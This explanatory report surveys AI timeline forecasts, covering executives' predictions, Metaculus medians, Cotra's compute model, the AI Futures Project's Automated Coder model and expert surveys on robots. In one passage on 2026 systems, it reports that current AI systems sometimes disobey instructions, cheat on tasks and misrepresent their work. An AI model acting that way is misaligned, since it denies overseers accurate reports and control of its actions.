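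In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to Harvey (2025), *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. The Information attributes a more exact date for the second target, March 2028, to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) repeats it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave probabilities in *Import AI 455* in May 2026. That September, he and Pachocki wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Hinton, Bengio and 18 others (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

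| Who | When and where | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | May 2023, company blog, with two colleagues | AI exceeds expert skill in most domains | "Conceivable" within ten years |
| Altman | September 2024, personal essay | Superintelligence | Possible in "a few thousand days", may take longer |
| Altman and Pachocki | October 2025, livestream | An automated research intern, then an automated AI researcher | September 2026, then March 2028 |
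| OpenAI | September 2026, OpenAI report | An automated AI researcher working under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | August 2023, podcast | AI that passes for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Possibly two or three years |
| Amodei | October 2024, essay | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | As early as 2026, possibly much later |
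| Amodei | January 2025, interview | "Powerful capabilities" | Two to three years |
| Amodei | 2025, Paris | Everything a human can do, at Nobel level in many fields | 2026 or 2027 |
| Amodei | January 2026, Davos | AI better than humans at everything | One to two years, "maybe a little longer" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2023, conference | AGI | A few years, maybe within a decade |
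| Hassabis | January 2025, interview | AGI | Probably three to five years |
| Hassabis | 2025, Paris | All human cognitive capabilities | 50% by the end of the decade |
| Hassabis | January 2026, Davos | The same | "Same kind of timeline"; later in the session, five to ten years |
| Elon Musk, xAI | May 2022, Twitter | AGI | Would be surprised if it had not come by 2029 |
| Musk | March 2024, X | AI smarter than any single human | Probably 2025 |
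| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026, newsletter | A frontier model that can train its own successor unaided | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023, Twitter | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years, without much confidence |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023, US Senate testimony | Human-level AI | Within two decades, possibly a few years |
| Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others | September 2026, Chan and colleagues | Automation of AI research projects that take months | Mid-2028, on "some tentative extrapolations" |
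| Yann LeCun | October 2024, X | Human-level AI | Several years if not a decade, perhaps much longer |
| Gary Marcus | Mid-2022, newsletter | AGI | Offered Musk a $100,000 bet against 2029 |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla | October 2025, podcast | AGI | About a decade |

Between August 2023 and January 2025, Amodei's forecast moved about seventeen months later, from a window of August 2025 to August 2026 to one of January 2027 to January 2028. Critics sometimes say that his AGI is always two to three years away, but his target also became much harder over that period, going from a system that holds a good conversation for an hour to one that outdoes Nobel laureates. Whether his forecast had moved later again by Davos in January 2026 depends on which of his 2025 remarks is the starting point. His "one to two years" at Davos gave the same window as in January 2025, but a somewhat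 later date than he had given in Paris. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which charts named people's forecasts over time, also shows Amodei's moving later during 2025.

Hassabis told the Davos audience that his timeline was still the same, with a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade. Later in the session he gave a range of five to ten years, or 2031 to 2036. The two forecasts are barely consistent, and both are later than the three to five years he gave in January 2025.

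Hinton and Bengio changed their forecasts the most. Hinton had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and Bengio had expected it to take decades or even centuries. Hinton said he changed his mind partly because he realised that digital systems can run as many copies and pool what each copy learns, which brains cannot do. Bengio changed his largely because of how well ChatGPT handled language. Both revised their forecasts about half a year before an October 2023 survey in which researchers put the HLMI date thirteen years earlier than before.

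### What a remark leaves out

ESPAI respondents get a written definition and give three points on a probability curve. Most of the statements in the table give one point at best. "As early as 2026" gives only the earliest date in a range, and someone who thinks 2026 has a 10% chance could honestly say it. "Conceivable within ten years" is an even weaker claim. Musk's remark about being surprised is stronger. It suggests a probability of perhaps 80% or 90% by 2029, though he did not give a number. Headlines tend to present all three statements as expectations that AGI will arrive by a given year.

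The targets are just as loosely defined, and they can change within one conversation. The forecast that the moderator put to Hassabis at Davos was for a system with all human *cognitive* capabilities. A few minutes later he said that he also counts working robotics as part of AGI. That would push the date back if robots lag, so his even odds by 2030 may not apply to both definitions. In the same session Amodei made two predictions, either of which a journalist could quote as his timeline. He said that a model might do most or all of a software engineer's work end to end within six to twelve months, and he stood by his claim that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. He explained that the jobs forecast runs later because employers and workers take time to adapt.

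OpenAI has set a firm date of March 2028 for its "automated AI researcher" but has described the system only vaguely. Harvey understood it as a system that handles entire research projects by itself, and The Information as one that can do more advanced research than an intern. According to Fortune (2026), it would set its own research questions. OpenAI's report of September 2026 describes a researcher that works "under human supervision". A system could meet this last description in March 2028 without meeting the others.

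The company declared the easier "research intern" target met in September 2026, based on its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The report gives no threshold for meeting the target, such as a share of tasks the system must complete. According to the report, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours during the preceding six months. This doesn't contradict the company's claim, since an intern can need help, but it shows how broad the term is.

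Like the early predictions, public remarks come only from people who choose to make them, and dull forecasts get little attention. FutureSearch observes that most famous people in AI make no specific prediction, and those who do rarely update it.

### Clark's probabilities and the September paper

Clark's forecast is the most precise in the table. He gives about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement. He doesn't expect this in 2026, and says that if pressed for a 2027 figure, he would give 30%. If he means by the end of 2027, his 50% point falls around the end of August 2028. His chance for 2028, if 2027 passes without such a system, would then be 30/70, or 43%.

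Clark gives a 40% chance that it won't have happened by the end of 2028. He writes that this would reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach, and people would have to invent something new. His probability curve therefore rises steeply for two years and then flattens out for an unknown period, so an average date would describe his forecast badly.

He starts from the view that AI research is mostly unglamorous engineering. Researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. New ideas such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, come only occasionally. AI already does much of the engineering. In one Anthropic test, models try to speed up the training code of a small language model. A person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Anthropic's models made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times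 faster in April 2026.

The evidence is weaker on research judgement. In a test where AI agents try to improve small open models by further training, the best scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, against 51% for the versions that human teams had produced. Clark bets that AI won't need to invent radical new ideas, but he says it cannot yet do so, and this is why he puts most of his probability after 2027.

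The researchers surveyed in 2023 also forecast when the job "AI researcher" would be automated, and they put it later than 2047. This is the closest comparison between a company insider's forecast and the field's, and the two are around twenty years apart. The forecasts are still about different events, because a model could train a successor while people remained better or cheaper at parts of the job.

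Chan and colleagues are more guarded than Clark alone. They write that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, "and possibly all of it", but give no probability. Some of the vagueness is probably because 22 people had to agree to sign the sentence. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity. Their signatures therefore don't commit their employers to a date.

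The paper matters for AGI forecasts because it addresses how quickly other advances would follow once AI can do AI research. If AI systems build better AI researchers, progress could speed up sharply, or fade because each further improvement is harder to find. Economists summarise this balance in a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress dies away after full automation. At 1 it continues at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about eighteen months.

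There may well be other obstacles. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and the limited data suggest that no such acceleration is possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, however capable its designers are, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. An automated researcher in March 2028 would therefore make AGI by 2030 much more plausible but not certain.

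### Money or inside knowledge

A common explanation for the early dates is that they help companies raise money. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes investors and laboratories organising around self-improving AI, with one start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, raising hundreds of millions of dollars for it. Researchers also want to work where they think the breakthrough will happen. Anthropic was raising money when Amodei spoke at Davos, and he told the audience that the company's revenue grows with the abilities of its models. An investor who expected AGI in 2060 would value such a company very differently from one who expected it in 2028.

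Amodei argued at Davos that AI could surpass people within a couple of years, and that the United States should therefore not sell advanced chips to China. He may be right about both, but the policy would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

The other explanation is that company heads know more. They see models before release and how their own staff's work is changing. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their most capable research systems internally first, so outsiders could miss a good deal of automation. By Anthropic's own count, for example, the share of its AI research and development that its systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, and outsiders could not have known this until the company published it.

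Neither explanation accounts for every forecast. If early dates came only from a need to raise money, people without a company to finance should give late ones. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and Bengio is an academic, yet both gave dates far earlier than the surveys of the time. Company heads also say things that are unlikely to help them sell their products. Amodei told Hassabis that he preferred his slower timeline and wished it were true, and Pachocki and Clark signed a paper in which they ask governments to consider limits on how fast AI may improve. The claim that warnings about a product's frightening power are advertising can't count as evidence, because the same could be claimed of any statement they made.

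Inside knowledge can explain only part of the gap between these forecasts and the field's, because seeing a model six months or a year early justifies a forecast perhaps only a year or two earlier, and the gap is much larger. Clark writes that his reasoning comes mainly from public papers and products, so an outsider could have reached the same 60%. Amodei and Hassabis both see unreleased models, yet their forecasts differ by several years. Amodei said at Davos that they differ mainly over how fast AI coding will close the loop in which AI improves AI. Hassabis thinks the loop will close more easily in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check its answers quickly, than in natural science, where someone has to run experiments.

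Selection probably also explains part of the gap. People who thought in 2010 or 2020 that human-level AI was a century away had little reason to found a company to build it, so heads of AI companies would give early dates even if they were sincere and had no private information.

The difference in targets is easy to overlook in this argument, since HLMI includes physical work and hardly any of the company heads' targets do. If surveyed researchers had answered about purely digital work, their date might have been earlier and the gap smaller. Incentives and inside knowledge have to explain only what is left, and they may both contribute. Incentives would do most to explain the confident tone and the convenient choice of words, and inside knowledge the forecasts for the next year or two. (Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds company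 leaders only slightly too optimistic about recent progress.)

### The case for a long wait

LeCun's main argument is that text contains too little information to learn about the world from. In a March 2024 interview, he compared the text used to train a language model with what a child sees. He estimated the text at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person about 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours, receiving 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times as much. He thinks this is why children quickly learn how objects behave, while a language model can pass a bar exam but not reliably understand what happens when someone pushes a table. He said language models could understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan only in a primitive way or not at all.

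His remedy is a "world model", which learns largely from video to predict in broad outline what will happen next, and plans by using those predictions to compare possible actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such systems, so he too now has a financial stake in his forecast.

LeCun also has a mathematical objection to systems that produce one word at a time. If each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, and no later step can repair it, the chance that an answer of *n* steps is still correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, only 37% of thousand-step answers would be correct. The assumption that errors can't be repaired is weak, because an agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again fixes many of its mistakes. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models complete half the time, based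 on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In figures that Clark quotes, that length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. This increase is hard to reconcile with errors that only accumulate, though it is little evidence about tasks in the physical world.

LeCun's timeline is less of an outlier than his reputation suggests. In October 2024 he said that Altman's "few thousand days" meant six to nine years and that he did not really disagree, though he added that it could take much longer. He differs from Altman mainly over the method. According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, he took no part in the September 2026 paper that his fellow Turing laureates signed.

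Marcus argues that neural networks do well near their training examples and fail unpredictably away from them, so making them larger leaves them unreliable. He wants to combine them with explicit symbols and rules, of the kind ordinary software uses. His 2022 bet with Musk is a model of how to pin down AGI. He listed five tasks and said that he would lose if one AI system could do any three by the end of 2029:

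- explain what is happening in a film
- answer questions about a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Musk never took it up.

In 2025 Marcus argued that the newest models had improved partly because they could use conventional programs, which he took as support for his own approach. That is a fair point about method, but it makes his position harder to test, because the success of these hybrid systems no longer counts against it. He did take a clear position on mathematics. Todd notes that Marcus called a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy", and that AI has since made much of the progress Schmidt expected.

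Karpathy agrees with more of what the companies say but still expects human-level AI to take about ten years. In October 2025 he told an interviewer that AI agents cannot learn on the job, because they lose whatever they pick up in one session by the next, whereas a new employee is more useful after six months. He also thinks that training by trial and error is crude, because it rewards every step that led to a right answer, including the bad ones. He concluded from his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before.

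He had also found coding agents of little help on an unusual project of his own. But in January 2026 he reported that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. This change removes one piece of his evidence, but an agent can write excellent code and still retain nothing from one day to the next.

The companies' own accounts of 2026 partly support the doubters. Chan and colleagues write that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can do. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what its researchers' agents produced. Hassabis thinks AGI may still require "one or two missing ingredients", chiefly the ability to come up with a good question or theory instead of answering someone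 else's question. Clark finds it a mildly discouraging sign that no machine has shown a more impressive flash of insight in the ten years since AlphaGo's Move 37, which no expert expected.

These people disagree with Clark about whether AI research can be automated before anyone discovers what language models lack. If it can, the models might make that discovery themselves, and LeCun could be right about their limits but wrong to expect a long delay. Otherwise, AI will keep improving at coding and mathematics without producing a machine that builds its successor. By Clark's account, the end of 2028 would be late enough to tell.

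## Forecasting platforms and timeline models since 2022

Company heads rarely revise a forecast in public or show how they reached it. Users of Metaculus, a website that scores people's predictions, can change their answers at any time, and the site shows the community's median date. Timeline modellers publish their inputs and calculations, so readers can see which assumption changed the date. In 2022, largely before ChatGPT's release, forecasts of both kinds shifted to earlier dates. In 2025 they shifted to later dates, and in 2026 to earlier ones again.

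### What the two Metaculus questions require

Metaculus opened the older of its two main AGI questions in January 2020. The original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, calls for one system that can do four things a typical college graduate finds easy:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
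- score 90% on a Winograd schema test, which checks common sense by asking what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

A purely digital system could do all of this. The system must be "unified", so a bundle of specialised programs doesn't count. It must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what is happening in the game. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it qualifies. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote. Metaculus now calls the target "weakly general AI".

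Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened in August 2020 and sets a harder target. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test that involves more than text and in which the judge tries to expose it as a machine. It also needs expertise in many fields and enough robotic skill to assemble a scale model car from instructions.

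### Most of the fall came before ChatGPT

The early median forecasts for weakly general AI came from few people and changed a lot. The first, 2050, came from about 20 forecasters. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported a drop to 2036 in April 2022, and readers replied that the median had already been 2032 in August 2020 and 2047 in October 2021. One reader noted that the number of forecasters had grown by 25% in a month, from 284 to 354. The median may have dropped because the newcomers expected AGI sooner than existing forecasters did.

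Several people recorded the medians over the following months. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the medians for 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) gives one from nine days after the release. For recent years, the sources are saved copies of Metaculus pages, including *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and the figures in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

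| When | Weakly general AI | General AI, with a robotic task | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | Leong |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Leong |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | | New Savanna |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
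| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The date for weakly general AI came forward by about 19 years in the year before ChatGPT, and by only about two more in the months after it. The date for general AI came forward by roughly 17 years before ChatGPT and nine after. Metaculus also opened a question about its best forecasters, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), and the answer was June 2030. The wider community had predicted that the top forecasters would say May 2035.

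In that same summer of 2022, surveyed AI researchers still expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2060, and their date moved only in the 2023 survey. HLMI is a much harder target, so the dates aren't comparable, but the timing of the changes is. Metaculus forecasters reacted to the models of early 2022. Forecasters quoted by Hadshar mention Gato, a single DeepMind network that could hold a conversation and play Atari games, which is close to what the weakly general question requires. The Metaculus community may have understood the evidence sooner than researchers did, or it may react more to news. Its forecast moved from 2032 to 2047 and back in under two years, which is some reason to suspect the second explanation.

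### Why the easier date moved later

AI systems improved greatly between spring 2023 and July 2026, yet the median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI moved later, from January 2026 to August 2028. Because more than three years passed between the two forecasts, the expected wait still shortened slightly, from nearly three years to about two.

The wording of the question is one reason the expected wait didn't shrink much more. The Turing test is probably the main obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, and Metaculus staff have taken it to mean a test by reasonably well-informed judges. A commercial chatbot fails such a test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. For example, a judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and identify the machine by its polite refusal.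 The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is also hard to check, since developers train on huge amounts of web text and rarely disclose what was in it. And a laboratory gains little from proving that its latest model can explore all the rooms of a 1980s video game. A system could easily have the required abilities for years before anyone shows that it meets the exact criteria.

But outdated criteria can't be the whole explanation. The question on general AI has no SAT or Atari clause, and its date also moved later, by more than three years between February and October 2025. Forecasters seem to have become less optimistic about AI in general then. Outdated criteria better explain the changes from October 2025 to July 2026, when the date for weakly general AI moved ten months later and the date for general AI moved eight months earlier. One would expect this if AI was improving but the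 wording of the weaker question was pushing its date back.

Then both dates came forward sharply. The general AI median was February 2033 on 4 September 2026, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project (2026) blog, and November 2030 seven weeks later. The weakly general date came forward by nearly a year between July and October. The awkward criteria had not changed, so forecasters must either have seen something that outweighed them or have started to expect a lenient ruling.

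In October, the middle half of the Metaculus community's probability for weakly general AI ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, so a quarter of the probability lay on dates already more than a month old. This can make sense, because the official date is the day when someone first publicly described a system that judges later accept. Some forecasters may think that such a system already exists and nobody has checked it. Others have probably not updated their forecasts.

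### What the gap says about robots

The two medians were 12 years apart in October 2022, about four in July 2026, and just over three in October 2026. The gap may not show how much longer forecasters expect robots to take than software, and its narrowing may not mean that robots are catching up.

The gap between the two questions' dates is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the expected delay for robots, because the general AI question also has stricter requirements unrelated to robots, such as the two-hour Turing test. If those take longer to meet than the weakly general requirements, the robot requirement accounts for less than the full gap. If the weakly general date is late because of that question's wording, a system might pass the harder digital tests before the weakly general question resolves, and the robot requirement would account for more than the full gap.

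In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a version of the general AI question that replaced the robot requirement with one about the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, according to the wording that Hadshar prints. (80,000 Hours describes the two definitions as the same.) The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. On the day the tournament closed, Metaculus forecasters gave an earlier date, 2040, even though their version required a robot. Who was answering made more difference than the robot requirement. Metaculus users who forecast AGI are probably unusually interested in AI, as 80,000 Hours points out.

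The robotic requirement is also narrow, since assembling a model car once would be weak evidence that a robot could clean an unfamiliar kitchen at an affordable price. For digital work, 80,000 Hours objects that the definition omits long projects and original scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Forecasts on a third Metaculus question make the gap look even less like a considered view. In October 2026, the median forecast was that superintelligence would arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. Only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI, and medians from different questions don't strictly add up. Some forecasters may also expect superintelligence to exist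 before anyone connects it to a robot arm, but the three dates still don't form a coherent forecast.

### Cotra's estimate from computing power

Metaculus gives dates without a method for deriving them. The best-known attempt at a method before ChatGPT was Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020. She forecast transformative AI, meaning software with at least as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. This threshold is easier to reach than HLMI because machines that only work alongside people could be enough.

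Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using the human brain as a guide. Her estimates ranged very widely, so she expressed them as a probability distribution. She then projected how much computation a well-funded project could afford each year as hardware prices fell, budgets rose and algorithms became more efficient. She took the share of the distribution within the project's budget by a given year as the chance that transformative AI would be affordable by then. That chance was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra's own median was about 2050.

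The result depends heavily on the economic inputs. When the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's training requirement but replaced some of her other inputs with superforecasters' estimates, the chance by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%. However, 80,000 Hours notes that events have already falsified the superforecasters' predictions about growth in training computation.

In August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT's release, Cotra brought her median forward to 2040. Her estimate and the Metaculus medians both show that some people who followed AI closely had changed their minds before ChatGPT drew the public's attention.

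### The AI Futures model

Later modellers could use a measured trend in what AI systems can do, which Cotra lacked. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. Its members also maintain a timeline model, released in December 2025. The model's main milestone is the "Automated Coder", reached when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group defines AGI, a later milestone, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so neither milestone requires robots.

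The original version of the model starts from the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. The modellers extrapolate it and choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. They measure progress in "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better software, so they convert the chosen horizon into an amount of effective compute. The model then simulates how quickly AI companies reach that amount. As AI does more of the coding, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster, which brings forward the date of the Automated Coder.

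A simplified calculation shows how much the inputs matter. Suppose that in April 2026 the best model completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time, and that a working year is 2,000 hours. To reach a horizon of one year, the figure must double about 11 times, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. A three-year horizon takes about 12.5 doublings. If every doubling takes equally long, the Automated Coder arrives on these dates:

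| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of work | January 2032 | June 2030 |
| 1 year of work | April 2031 | December 2029 |

The doubling time matters more here than the required horizon, because a threefold error in the horizon adds only about one and a half doublings.

The assumption that doublings take equally long matters even more. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the one-year horizon arrives in July 2028, instead of December 2029 with equal doublings. The three-year horizon follows two months later, and an infinitely long one would arrive by August 2029, because the shrinking intervals add up to 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the one-year horizon arrives in about June 2032, roughly four years later than with shrinking intervals.

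### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was already later than 2027. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly harder milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. The group's model at the time gave December 2028, but Lifland had added time for mistakes in the model that he couldn't identify.

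With the new model, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder in December 2025 was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. Kokotajlo explained that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

Press reports made this shift look larger than it was. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, with 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Readers could easily mistake 2034 for a new AGI date, or for Kokotajlo's own forecast. The article's coding date fits Lifland's median rather than Kokotajlo's, so the article appears to compare a scenario built around Kokotajlo's median with Lifland's forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that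 their medians had shifted gradually. To reduce the confusion, they changed the default settings on the model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's.

By April the medians had moved earlier again, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change partly to METR's revised measurements, which showed a faster trend, and to new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, that had kept up with it. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, a judgement he made because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because of a measurement. The group also gave some weight to the rapid growth in revenue from coding agents and to AI company researchers who still predicted even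 earlier dates.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and look at the same data, but their forecasts were still two years apart. In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland wrote that apart from the model's settings, the biggest difference is probably intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents leads to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while to Lifland it feels slower.

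### Other ways to extrapolate

By August 2026 the group no longer wanted to rely mainly on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They also use AI company revenue, and each author decides how to weight the three measures.

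The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the *gain* from AI (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles engineers' speed, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

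However, nobody has measured today's uplift well. In one study, METR found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of four times, but they have reasons to overestimate. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 moves the result to about spring 2030, while starting from 4 gives autumn 2027.

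Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date for the Automated Coder, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he chose the inputs to all three and already had a date in mind. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but accept that they may have been unconsciously biased. Brendan Halstead, the third author, trusted the output less. The model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60%, and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035, which he cut to 80%.

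Their dates moved only slightly earlier in August, but the authors also clarified what they were forecasting. Previously, only some of them had allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government limits on AI development. They all now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who thinks governments or companies will hold development back would therefore expect later dates.

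## When experts expect robots to match people at physical work

Timeline models such as the one from the AI Futures Project cover only software. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) also gives dates for robots, because it asks about four physical tasks and three jobs that involve working with things or people in person. In October 2023, respondents gave robots an even chance of matching a shop employee at folding laundry by about 2029, and of wiring a new house by 2040. They expected most digital tasks sooner, but the three tasks they expected last were all mental.

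### What the physical questions ask

The four tasks require quite different things of a robot, according to their full wording in Grace and colleagues. The laundry robot must match the median clothing-store employee in quality and speed. The LEGO robot gets the pieces and instructions and must be able to build any set, using no hardware designed for the purpose. The running robot must have two legs and beat the fastest people over five kilometres of city streets. The electrician robot gets a one-sentence description of the job, plus whatever a human electrician would know about the house, and must install the wiring without further help.

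For all four tasks, the forecast date is for a demonstration. A task counts as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year of trying, so a 50% chance by 2030 could mean a working robot in 2031. The questions set no limit on price, so a laundry robot that cost a million dollars would count.

The questions about jobs come closer to describing a useful product. A machine must be able to do the whole job better and more cheaply than a person, even if no employer has bought one. None of the seven questions describes a robot with human-level generality, which could fold the laundry, wire the house and then learn a third job.

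| Milestone | 50% year in 2016 survey | 50% year in 2023 survey | Fall in the wait from 2022 to 2023, in years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | | | |
| Fold laundry | 2022 | 2028–2030 | 0.7 (−3.4 to 4.7) |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | 2030–2033 | −0.4 (−2.6 to 1.7) |
| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | 2028 | 2030–2033 | 3.5 (0.3 to 6.8) |
| Wire a new house | Not asked | 2040 | Not asked in 2022 |
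| **Jobs with physical work** | | | |
| Truck driver | 2027 | About 2035 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.4) |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | 2032–2035 | 3.5 (1.0 to 5.9) |
| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 | 5.9 (0.3 to 11.6) |
| **Digital tasks and jobs** | | | |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | 2028 or earlier | 2.5 (−0.7 to 5.7) |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | 2028 or earlier | 1.2 (−0.2 to 2.7) |
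| Prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 2045 | −0.1 (−7.4 to 7.2) |
| AI researcher | 2096–2140, depending on region | Later than surgeon, before 2116 | 21.8 (8.6 to 35.1) |

For 2023, Grace and colleagues give an exact number of years only for the tasks expected last. The ranges in the table are estimates based on each task's position in a chart that orders the milestones by forecast date. Laundry, for example, falls between fine-tuning a language model, which experts gave AI an even chance of doing by 2028, and writing a bestseller, for which the date was about 2030. Truck driving falls between two tasks that were both forecast to be 12 years away.

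The last column uses only answers from people who gave years rather than probabilities. The two surveys were about 1.3 years apart, so if the expected wait fell by 1.3 years, the expected date did not change.

### Physical tasks come late, but not last

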